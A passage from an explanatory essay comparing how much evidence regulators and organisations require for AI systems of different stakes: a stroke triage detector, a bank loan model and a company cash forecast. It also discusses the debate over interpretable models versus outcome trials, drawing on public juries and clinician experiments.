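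A profile should be much quicker to write than a full standard, because it can cite existing tests. With ten test methods and 30 uses, the layered approach needs ten method documents and 30 lists of limits, whereas 30 self-contained standards would have to define up to 300 tests. Agreeing on the limits may still be slow, because they are the most contentious part.

Not every low-stakes use needs an official profile. A company could write its own profile for the cash forecast, with the finance director's approval. For high-stakes uses where nobody yet knows the right limits, Bisconti and Galisai suggest releasing a system in stages, with restrictions and close monitoring, until there is enough evidence to set those limits.

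### Uses that change after approval

The use of a system can also change without anyone retraining or updating the model. A hospital that bought a stroke detector to sort the radiologist's list may start to rely on it at night, when the radiologist takes three hours to read a scan. A lender may start using a marketing tool's customer categories to decide who gets credit.

EU law covers some of these changes. The European Commission explains that an organisation can take on the duties of a system's provider if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The lender would then be responsible for testing the marketing tool as a credit model. The Commission must also review the list of high-risk uses every year and can add new ones.

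But the stroke detector's official purpose may not have changed. The hospital still uses it to flag suspected strokes, though with slower supervision. Bisconti and Galisai want providers to decide in advance which changes, including shifts in operating conditions, will trigger a new evaluation. For this to work, somebody has to monitor the conditions as well as the model. The hospital's logs could show how long radiologists take to read each scan, and a rise from one hour to three should trigger a new test even if the software's accuracy has not changed.

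### Choosing a convenient description

When obligations depend on the use, a provider can save money by describing the use in a way that carries fewer obligations. For example, it could sell a credit model as a tool for travel loans, or as fraud detection because the model also checks documents.

Under the Commission's draft, a provider can't avoid the rules for high-risk systems by putting a disclaimer in its terms of service if its advertising or examples promote a high-risk use. Adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a system either. A provider also can't avoid the rules by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts, because authorities judge the combination as a whole. A supplier that says its model is only for non-essential loans has to demonstrate this to the authority.

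The draft could also affect general-purpose chatbots. If a company presents its chatbot as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as intended, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A chatbot that a loan officer could easily use to assess applicants might therefore count as high-risk. Many companies would presumably respond by excluding such uses more clearly, but that would help only if they also stopped promoting them.

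Providers can also claim an exemption for a system that is on the Annex III list but does only a minor task, such as sorting documents or preparing material for a human decision. They make this assessment themselves, but must document it and register the system in an EU database. The exemption isn't available for systems that profile people, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour, as most consumer credit models do.

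A supplier that calls its product a fraud detector doesn't need this exemption, because it is claiming that the list doesn't cover the product. The draft's registration duty applies to systems that use the exemption, so this supplier may not have to register anything. Authorities can fine a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules, but only if they discover the misclassification.

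## Does assurance in medicine and finance follow the stakes?

Medical regulators also start from what a maker says its product is for, so a convenient description can reduce the proof required. A regulator or an authorised assessor examines a stroke detector before anyone can sell it, whereas a bank examines its own loan model, and a supervisor may check how well it does so. Usually nobody outside the company examines a cash forecast.

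### Putting the stroke detector in a class

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published a scheme that grades medical software from category I to category IV, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the software's output affects treatment. European guidance matches these categories to the classes in the EU's medical device regulation (MDR), which run from I through IIa and IIb to III.

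| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives decisions, for example by triage | Software only informs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV, class III | III, class IIb | II, class IIa |
| Serious | III, class IIb | II, class IIa | I, class IIa |
| Not serious | II, class IIa | I, class IIa | I, class IIa |

A detector that moves suspected strokes up the radiologist's list drives decisions about a critical condition, so it belongs in category III and class IIb. The same software sold to diagnose strokes without a radiologist would be in category IV and class III. The match between categories and classes is only indicative, and an assessor could argue for putting even the first version in class III because a missed stroke can kill. Still, the grid follows the stakes fairly well, at least for severe errors.

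The United States sorts medical devices into three classes, for low, moderate and high risk. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put stroke triage software in class II, the moderate one. But the classes barely distinguish one AI product from another. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices, all of which the FDA had put in class II. The differences lie instead in "special controls", which are requirements that the FDA writes for one type of device.

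*Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) sets out FDA's special controls for the stroke detector. The software may notify a specialist about a scan, but it must not mark a location on the image or remove any scan from the reading list. Radiologists still read every scan as usual, so a patient whose stroke the software misses should be no worse off than in a hospital without it.

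That holds only if radiologists read the other scans as promptly as before. The FDA listed as a risk that an alert for one patient may delay the reading of other patients' scans.

### What the maker has to show

Makers usually manage these risks under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. The maker lists the hazards, estimates how likely and severe the harm from each would be, reduces the risks, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

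Suppose a detector misses 5% of strokes, and the radiologist reads the scan too late in one in ten of those cases. Then one stroke patient in 200 gets late treatment after a miss. The maker could lower the alarm threshold, add a warning light for when the software stops working, or tell hospitals in the instructions not to rely on the detector. ISO 14971 requires makers to prefer a safer design to a warning, but the maker decides whether one in 200 is acceptable, much as a provider does under the AI Act.

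The FDA's special controls are more specific. The maker must show that triage works, for example that specialists see flagged scans sooner. The test scans must include enough cases from each important patient group and scanner type to report a separate result, with a margin of error, for each. The instructions must report these results and describe when the software may fail. These controls are close to the stroke detection profile sketched earlier, but they set no maximum miss rate.

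Viz.ai submitted the first such product in September 2017, and the FDA authorised it the following February. According to the FDA, the company ran the software on 300 existing CT images and compared its results with those of two neuroradiologists. It also supplied evidence from real use that the software could alert a specialist sooner.

Three hundred images is a small sample for a condition this serious. Even if every image had shown a blocked vessel and the software had found them all, the test would have excluded only miss rates above 1%, by the 3/*n* rule. The evidence on time was arguably more valuable for a triage tool.

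Viz.ai used the "De Novo" route, which is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device. Later makers could use an easier route called 510(k), in which they show that their product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 85 later clearances in the category that the FDA created for Viz.ai. These came from 27 groups of manufacturers and include new versions of old products and triage software for other conditions. What the FDA chose to require in 2018 has therefore shaped the evidence for the whole category.

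Alshahrani analysed 1,614 AI authorisations up to June 2026 and found that 96.2% used the 510(k) route. Only 21 went through premarket approval, the route for high-risk devices, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

In Europe, a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products) checks the maker's quality system and technical file for medical devices in class IIa and above. Makers of most class I devices can certify their own products. A maker must also write a clinical evaluation based on its own or published studies. The European Commission has proposed changes to several of these rules.

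### Updates and monitoring after sale

Device regulators traditionally approve a fixed version of a product, which suits a hip implant better than software that its maker keeps retraining. In 2022 the US Congress therefore let makers submit a predetermined change control plan along with the product. For example, a maker could plan to retrain the detector for a new make of scanner, test it on that scanner's images of 400 strokes, and release the update only if it misses no more strokes than it did before retraining. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make the change without another submission.

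Few makers do this. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues found approved plans for only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers call this a missed opportunity and suspect that makers face unidentified barriers. Some makers may not intend to change their products much. The EU's AI Act also lets providers describe changes in advance, but its high-risk rules don't apply to medical devices yet.

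After a device is sold, its maker must report serious incidents in both the United States and Europe. In Europe, the maker of a class IIb device must also update a safety report every year. These duties work best for failures that somebody notices, such as a crash that stops all alerts. If the software and the radiologist both miss a small stroke, the error may go unreported because nobody noticed it.

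The FDA seems to share this worry. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* describes a paper in which the agency noted that makers test many AI devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, and that changes in patients or clinical practice can make the devices less reliable. The agency asked for ideas on measuring performance in real use.

In April 2026 the FDA also refused a petition to exempt some radiology AI from review before sale. The petition covered triage software, the category that includes the stroke detector, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency's reasons included variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after sale. If the FDA doubts it would notice failures after sale, it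 has good reason to require review beforehand.

### A loan model and a cash forecast go through model risk management

Banks test their models under a practice called model risk management. In April 2011, after the financial crisis, American supervisors described how to do this in a document known as SR 11-7. They expected banks to list their models, have each one tested by people who didn't build it, compare its predictions with what happened, and review it at least once a year. Their central idea was "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with enough expertise, independence and influence to get a model changed.

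The Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority published similar principles, SS1/23, in 2023 for banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The principles took effect in May 2024. The regulator expects banks to sort their models into tiers by importance and complexity, and to make a senior manager responsible for the whole system.

A new loan model would go through roughly these steps. The bank records the model's purpose, owner and data in its inventory. It then grades the model's importance, probably rating it high if the model decides a large share of lending. Validators from another team then question the assumptions, compare the model with a simpler one, and test it on loans from a later period than its training data.

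Once the model is in use, the bank back-tests it. Suppose the model predicts that 60 of 2,000 borrowers (3%) will default. If defaults are independent, chance alone would usually produce between 45 and 75. Ninety defaults would suggest that the model is too optimistic or that a recession has hit many borrowers at once, and the validators would have reason to investigate.

Back-testing can't show how many of the applicants the bank refused would have repaid. The bank could find out by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, but this would mean some extra losses. So the usual checks are good at finding errors that lose the bank money but poor at detecting mistaken refusals.

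A treasurer at an ordinary company might use the same method to check the cash forecast. If the forecast gives a range that should contain the actual cash flow in 90% of weeks, four or more misses in a 13-week quarter would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. The treasurer could review the forecast after the fourth miss.

A bank would probably grade a forecast of its own cash as important, because a bank that runs out of cash can't pay its depositors. This higher grade is justified even if the mathematics is identical to the company's.

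### The American rewrite of April 2026

American bank supervisors loosened their checks two weeks after the FDA insisted on keeping its own. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies on 17 April, replaced the earlier guidance, SR 11-7. The law firm Davis Polk describes the new approach as more "principles-based".

The revised guidance still includes inventories, independent challenge, validation and monitoring. But the agencies now state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. They expect the guidance to be relevant mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They also let a bank that urgently needs a model use it before validating it, with extra limits or monitoring.

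Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists the other documents the agencies withdrew, including a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models. That guide was probably the closest thing American bank supervisors had to a standard for the loan model.

In their new guidance, the agencies ask banks to grade each model by its "materiality", which combines how much business depends on the model with what the model is for. They define model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", and their examples are financial losses, errors in accounts and bad decisions about risk, which are mostly problems for the bank. A model that handles a small programme of emergency loans might count as immaterial, even if a wrong refusal leaves a family without heating. Laws on lending and discrimination give that family some protection, but the grade mostly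 doesn't account for the harm to them.

The agencies also exclude generative AI, such as chatbots, and "agentic" AI, which acts on its own, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. A bank must decide how to control what the guidance doesn't cover. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

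Under the exclusion, the guidance covers a statistical formula with ten variables but not a chatbot that summarises applications for a loan officer. This is odd, because the chatbot's mistakes could also lead to wrong refusals and are harder to predict. The British principles, as published in 2023, cover models with qualitative or numerical outputs, so they could apply to the chatbot's summaries.

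Medical regulators haven't settled how to handle generative AI either. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* reports that in Europe, Prof Valmed, a tool that uses a language model to search medical guidelines, entered the market in 2025 as a class IIb device.

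### The three cases side by side

| | Stroke detector | Loan model at a large US bank | Cash forecast at an ordinary company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The FDA in the US, a notified body in the EU | Bank staff who didn't build it, or outside reviewers | The treasurer or finance director |
| Main evidence | List of hazards, accuracy on old scans, results by group and scanner, time to alert a specialist | Review of design and data, tests on later loans, comparison with other models | Comparison with the old method and with the bank balance |
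| Before or after use | Mostly before | Before, with exceptions, then continuously | Mostly after |
| What triggers a new check | A significant change outside an approved plan, or a serious incident | Worse predictions, a new purpose, or a change in customers or markets | Unusually large errors |
| What happens without the check | The maker can't legally sell it | Supervisors act only if the bank is unsafe or breaks the law | Nothing, unless the company loses money |

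The order of the columns roughly matches how serious and permanent an error is. The stroke detector gets the earliest and most independent check. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for credit scoring will eventually make the checks on the loan model somewhat more like those on the detector.

### Few authorised devices have prospective evidence

A strict procedure doesn't guarantee strong evidence. The best test of a medical device is usually a prospective study, which researchers plan before collecting results from new patients. In a retrospective study, they use old records, so they can't see how doctors would have reacted to the software. Four groups of researchers have counted how many FDA-authorised AI devices had prospective evidence.

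| Study | Devices | Prospective evidence | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | 691 | 53 (8%) | Any prospective data in FDA summaries |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | 53 (6%) | Prospective or randomised studies in FDA records |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717, all in radiology | 33 (5%) | Prospective testing in FDA summaries |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | 34 (2.5%) | Registered trials linked to the device |

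All four papers used the FDA's public list, so they largely describe the same products. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found some kind of clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices. The records stated that there had been none for 218 devices and were unclear for the other 180. Only 12 of the studies were randomised. But about half of the 505 records didn't specify the study's design, so there could be more prospective studies than the records show.

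Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025), in *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, also found that makers had tested the software together with a person for only 56 of 717 devices. This gap is worrying for products like the stroke detector, whose place in class II depends on what the radiologist does.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) gives the lowest count. The three devices in the title had trials that measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. The researchers found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could easily have missed a trial that began after clearance. Their table also lists four of the 34 trials as retrospective. They found trials for three radiology devices, whereas Sivakumar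 and colleagues found prospective testing for 33, so the paper's count is better read as a count of easily traced registered trials.

It would also be unreasonable to demand a trial with deaths as the outcome for every device. About a quarter of the authorisations that Alshahrani counted were for imaging systems such as scanners and ultrasound machines, where AI may only reduce noise in the picture. A retrospective test may be enough for that. A stroke detector should be judged by whether patients get treatment sooner and recover better, which can't be measured using old scans.

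Europe is harder to assess because it has no comparable public list. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) searched for published evidence on 100 radiology products approved for sale there and found none for 64 of them. Sivakumar and colleagues note that studies of clinical outcomes have since become more common in Europe, while approvals of new radiology AI have fallen. Stricter rules may have caused both changes, but nobody has shown this.

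### Do untested devices fail more often?

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 authorised AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. It also recorded whether each device's public summary reported no clinical validation, a retrospective study or a prospective one.

Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls. The makers attributed 109 of these to errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices.

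After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020, the researchers found that devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with validated devices (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). If 4% of validated devices had a recall, that would imply about 10% of the others did. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with those from private companies, which the researchers suggest may reflect investor pressure to launch quickly.

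These results fit the idea that skipping tests lets bad products through, but hardware could explain part of both associations. Many AI devices are physical machines, which can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. In the data of Windecker and colleagues, makers had recalled about 12% of devices that combined software with hardware and about 2% of software-only devices. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for whether a device included hardware. Large public companies make many of the scanners, and a scanner with a small AI feature may not need a clinical study to get clearance.

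Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. A recall may only mean that the maker corrected a fault, and a careful company may announce more recalls than a careless one. Lee and colleagues left out software updates that makers didn't label as recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

Even so, a second dataset supports the finding. In Windecker and colleagues' data, 2.6% of devices with a reported clinical study were recalled, compared with 7.8% of devices whose records stated there was none. This comparison has the same problem with hardware. A study of software-only devices would tell us much more about the stroke detector, and researchers could probably do it with existing records.

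### What happens when bank models fail

Nobody can do the same count for banks, because banks don't publish their model inventories, supervisors keep most of their findings confidential, and there is no public database of recalled credit models. Outsiders learn about problems mostly when a failure is too large to hide.

The best-known case happened at JPMorgan in 2012, the year after SR 11-7 came out. A trading unit adopted a new model to measure the risk of its positions. The bank's internal task force reported in January 2013 that staff ran the model by copying figures by hand between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which halved the result. The unit's positions looked less risky than they were, and they eventually lost about $6 billion.

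JPMorgan's independent model reviewers had approved the model, so that check failed. The faulty formula wasn't the only cause, because traders had built the positions and managers had let them grow. But the case shows that a bank can follow the steps of model risk management and get little protection from them. The agencies' 2026 definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. The risk model itself would still count, but its reviewers would have to look at the spreadsheets too.

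A failure at the American credit bureau Equifax in 2022 is closer to the loan case. For about three weeks, a coding mistake produced wrong credit scores, which lenders used. Equifax said that fewer than 300,000 people had their score shift by 25 points or more. The lenders had bought the scores from a supplier, and the Federal Reserve acknowledges in its guidance that a bank may not get to see a supplier's code or data. It recommends monitoring the results instead. Such monitoring takes months for a loan model, so a three-week fault would be over before back-testing could find it. A daily check for a jump in the average score would be much faster.

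These two cases show how bank models can fail but not how often, so there is no good way to tell whether banks' continuous internal checks work better or worse than medicine's checks before sale.

### Formal checks and improvised ones

Interviews can reveal some of what companies don't publish. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews from March and April 2026 with 18 senior practitioners about how they decide whether to trust generative AI, both as a tool for writing software and as a part of products. Their companies ranged from telecoms and defence to banking and educational technology, but none was a medical firm.

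In safety-critical and regulated work, people mostly relied on formal assurance. An architect of driver assistance systems worked to a target of one failure in 100 million hours and followed international car safety standards. A retail bank's own policy required an engineer there to keep a human in the loop for every AI system.

In companies that sell business software and services, the checks were more improvised. One interviewee, in financial analytics, treated the AI like a junior developer and had several models check each other's work. Another said AI output needed constant validation, but the company had no system for it. People across this group complained that AI produced code faster than they could review it.

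Law and industry rules explain this pattern about as well as the stakes do. Bosch and colleagues put the retail bank in the regulated group but placed a payments firm and an insurance software firm among the business services, although a faulty payment system can do as much damage as a faulty banking app. They observe that regulated companies get their rules from outside, while the others have to create their own.

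Formal methods also don't guarantee good assurance. The car architect said that "we don't have trustworthiness at all", because the methods for proving it lag well behind the technology. The bank engineer admitted that the bank's caution held back useful applications, which the bank accepted in exchange for lower risk.

Bosch and colleagues suggest comparing how much an AI is allowed to do with how well the company can check and contain it, since too much freedom creates danger and too many checks waste money. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, and their 18 interviews are too few to establish it. They used a language model to help summarise the interviews but took the quotations from the transcripts.

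### Where history and legal labels matter more than stakes

The proof required of an AI product matches the stakes better in broad outline than in detail. The product most likely to cause permanent harm must pass an outside check before use, while the one whose owner quickly sees and pays for its mistakes faces almost no outside checking. Within each field, regulators also require more proof when a model matters more. The exceptions come mostly from old laws and the boundaries of legal categories.

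American device law automatically puts any new kind of device that wasn't on the market before 28 May 1976 in class III, "regardless of the level of risk" it poses, until the FDA reclassifies it. A harmless new device therefore needs a special decision, while a riskier one may reach the market more easily if it resembles an older product. Alshahrani found that only 1.5% of radiology authorisations used the De Novo or premarket approval routes, against 11.2% in other specialties. Radiology isn't obviously safer, so a more likely explanation is that it had AI products early and new ones have many predecessors to cite.

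Europe also has AI products that were certified under older rules. In 2022, *How AI should be used in radiology* recorded whether each of 139 products was certified under the MDR or under the older directive it replaced in May 2021. The directive let makers certify much of their diagnostic software themselves, so two products that did the same job could have faced very different checks because they launched in different years.

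Legal categories also match the stakes poorly. US law exempts hospital administrative software from device regulation, which makes sense for billing but not for a scheduling tool that a hospital uses for triage. The FDA could argue that such a tool has become a device, but only if the agency learns how the hospital uses it. Similarly, the American guidance is aimed at a bank with $35 billion in assets and not at one with $25 billion, though a wrong refusal harms an applicant just as much at either. A bank's size is a reasonable guide to the danger it poses to the financial system, but not to the harm it does to one customer.

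The amount of evidence seems to depend heavily on how easy test data are to obtain. A large lender can test a model on 50,000 old loans in an afternoon, while Viz.ai had to get two neuroradiologists to read 300 scans to test its stroke detector. The loan model may therefore be tested on far more cases, although an error by the stroke detector is usually worse. Hospitals could narrow this gap by pooling scans and recording what later happened to the patients, so that every new detector could be tested on the same large set.

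## Do higher stakes call for more explanation?

A large shared set of scans would show how often a stroke detector is wrong, but not why. Many researchers believe that hospitals need to know why, more than businesses do. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, write that giving reasons for predictions is "more important than usual" in health systems. *AI agents in Alzheimer’s disease management* (2026) cites a systematic review that makes a more careful claim, that an opaque but accurate model can be acceptable for low-risk screening, while high-risk interventions need a full justification.

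People want explanations for at least four purposes, though, and the stakes don't affect every purpose in the same way. A developer wants to find faults in the model before anyone relies on it. A radiologist or loan officer wants help deciding whether to accept a particular output. A person who loses out wants to contest the decision. A supervisor wants to check that the organisation understands its own system.

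### The model that learned asthma was protective

The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Hospitals hoped to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, but the project also tried a method that produced readable rules. One of these rules was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

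The rule fit the data because doctors had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as removing asthma from the data, but they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received prompt care, the networks might have classed them as safe to send home. So the researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate method whose weights they could read and change.

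More testing on old records wouldn't have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in the test set had received the same intensive care, so treating asthma as protective would have improved the model's score.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a model that gives each patient a risk score of the form

β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each xⱼ is one fact about the patient, such as age, and each fⱼ is a curve that a doctor can see on a graph. The second sum covers a few pairs of facts that matter in combination. The pneumonia model had 46 single terms and 10 pairs.

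The researchers trained the interpretable model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. They scored each model by the chance that it gave a patient who died a higher risk than one who survived. The interpretable model scored 0.857, compared with 0.849 and 0.846 for two opaque methods and 0.843 for logistic regression. The old neural networks had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so the interpretable model roughly matched them. On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, it tied with the best opaque method.

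The asthma effect appeared again, but this time a doctor could fix it by deleting or redrawing one graph. The graphs also showed chest pain and chronic lung disease lowering the predicted risk, probably for the same reason.

The asthma graph is a fault only for some uses of the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the unedited model correct for a health insurer, which presumably wants to know how patients fare under the care they normally get. The same model needs to be corrected before it is used to guide treatment.

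In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. Rudin is as critical of post-hoc explanations as of opaque models. An explanation that matched the model in every case could replace it. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the user doesn't know which. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), a tutorial, adds that most people never try to build an interpretable alternative.

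That last complaint seems fair, and Caruana's results show what a serious attempt can achieve. But the method works well when the inputs are a few dozen named facts, like those in a loan application or a company's invoices. A brain scan consists of millions of pixels, and no doctor could check a graph for each. (The pneumonia model did use findings from chest X-rays, such as a collapsed lung, but somebody had already read the X-ray.) Rudin also proposes interpretable models for images, but at present it is easier to insist on an interpretable model for lending than for diagnosis from scans, which is the reverse of what the common claim suggests.

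### Proof by outcome

Other researchers would rather have evidence that a system works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) pointed out that doctors have long prescribed treatments without knowing how they work, including aspirin, which they gave patients for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) called for "rigorous internal and external validation" as a more direct route to what people want from explanations.

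A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is an example of such proof. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026. The trial randomly divided about 106,000 women into two groups. Radiologists used AI to read the mammograms of one group, and two radiologists read each mammogram in the other group without it. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, against 73.8% without, so it missed about a quarter fewer, and it raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this could be due to chance, and the results don't yet show whether fewer women die.

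People can interpret these numbers without following the software's reasoning. The numbers also measure how well radiologists and software do together, which is what a hospital cares about.

A trial like this would probably have caught a harmful pneumonia model, but only if somebody checked the results for the patients it harmed. Suppose, in an invented example, that 500 of 10,000 patients have asthma. A new model cuts the death rate among the other 9,500 from 10% to 9%, which saves 95 people, but it sends asthmatics home and raises their death rate from 8% to 14%, which kills 30. The trial looks like a success because there are 65 fewer deaths overall. A doctor who had seen the asthma graph would have asked for a separate count of deaths among asthmatics.

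People who favor interpretable models and people who favor trials disagree less than they seem to. An interpretable model helps developers see where to look for harm, and a trial tests whether the harm occurs. If developers can't make the model interpretable, they have to guess which groups to check, and checking more groups requires a larger trial.

### What two citizens' juries chose

Patients and applicants might have their own views on this trade-off. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports on two citizens' juries that met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members of the public, chosen to resemble the population of England. The jurors spent five days hearing expert witnesses, discussing the evidence and voting.

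They considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applications, and deciding which offenders to offer a rehabilitation programme. For each use they chose between three systems.

| | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: less accurate than a human expert, full explanation | 0 | 1 (3%) | 7 (19%) | 15 (42%) |
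| B: as accurate as an expert, partial explanation | 5 (14%) | 2 (6%) | 20 (56%) | 13 (36%) |
| C: more accurate than an expert, no explanation | 31 (86%) | 33 (92%) | 9 (25%) | 8 (22%) |
| Jurors who thought an explanation very or fairly important | 10 (28%) | 13 (36%) | 24 (67%) | 26 (72%) |

In both medical cases the jurors overwhelmingly preferred the system that didn't explain its decisions. They wanted the diagnosis most likely to save the patient, and noted that doctors don't normally explain how they diagnose a stroke. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, where "you just need to know that you won".

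The jurors reasoned differently about jobs. They cared less about accuracy because they doubted that there was one best person for a job. They also thought feedback could help a rejected candidate do better next time. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and thought an explanation could help an offender change. A few jurors did want explanations in medicine, for instance to help patients avoid a second stroke or to establish who was responsible for a fatal error.

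Stakes alone can't account for these votes, since a stroke and a criminal case are both serious. The jurors seem to have considered what the person could do with an explanation and whether the data might be biased. According to HeRC's *Citizens Juries on Explainable AI*, most jurors also thought that automated decisions generally need no explanation where human decisions wouldn't usually get one.

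The study has serious limits, and none of its scenarios involved finance. The organisers made up the accuracy levels to give jurors a clear choice, so nobody could vote for a model that was both interpretable and highly accurate, like the one for pneumonia. The sample was only 36 people, and jurors who deliberate for a week influence each other. In the recruitment scenario, the Manchester jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose B. The witnesses for the medical scenarios included a kidney patient and a support worker from a stroke charity, but those for the other scenarios were recruiters and criminal justice experts, with no rejected applicant or offender among them.

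A newer experiment, reported in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025), fills that last gap. In it, 468 people, mostly in the UK, imagined choosing a system for an organisation. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four uses for the system: diagnosing eye disease, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. Participants could choose a fully transparent system with 75% accuracy, a partly transparent one with 85%, or an opaque one with 95%.

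The odds of choosing a more accurate system over a more transparent one were about 1.9 times as high in medicine as in credit scoring or hiring. The juries also favoured accuracy more in medicine, but the size of the difference was not the same. Under the fitted model, about 41% of people would choose the more accurate system for medicine and about 27% for credit if they heard about error rates and didn't have to justify their choice. All the experimental conditions together explained only about 4% of the variation in choices. People who generally trusted technology more were also more likely to favour accuracy.

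The public doesn't seem to share the view that medicine needs explanations more than lending does. Doctors may feel differently. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% of the 33 physicians surveyed agreed that it was important for AI to explain a diagnosis. But they didn't have to give up any accuracy in exchange, and doctors may have to answer for a mistake in a way that jurors don't. In the same survey, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses despite the explanations.

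### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran one of the largest experiments on this question, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely each of three possible causes was. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

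Each clinician then saw six cases with AI predictions. Three came from a reasonably accurate model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the prediction.

| Clinicians' accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
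|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models hurt far more than the standard model helped. The heatmaps recovered only about a fifth of the loss, and even that gain could be due to chance. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that some heatmaps plainly highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of older patients. The clinicians apparently saw that the model was relying on bones but didn't conclude that they should ignore the model.

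Heatmaps are a crude kind of explanation because they show which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but not what in those parts mattered. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tried a richer kind with ten clinicians who estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their model compares parts of an image with images from its training data, so a clinician can see, for example, that a fetus resembles one at 30 weeks. This approach is close to what Rudin recommends.

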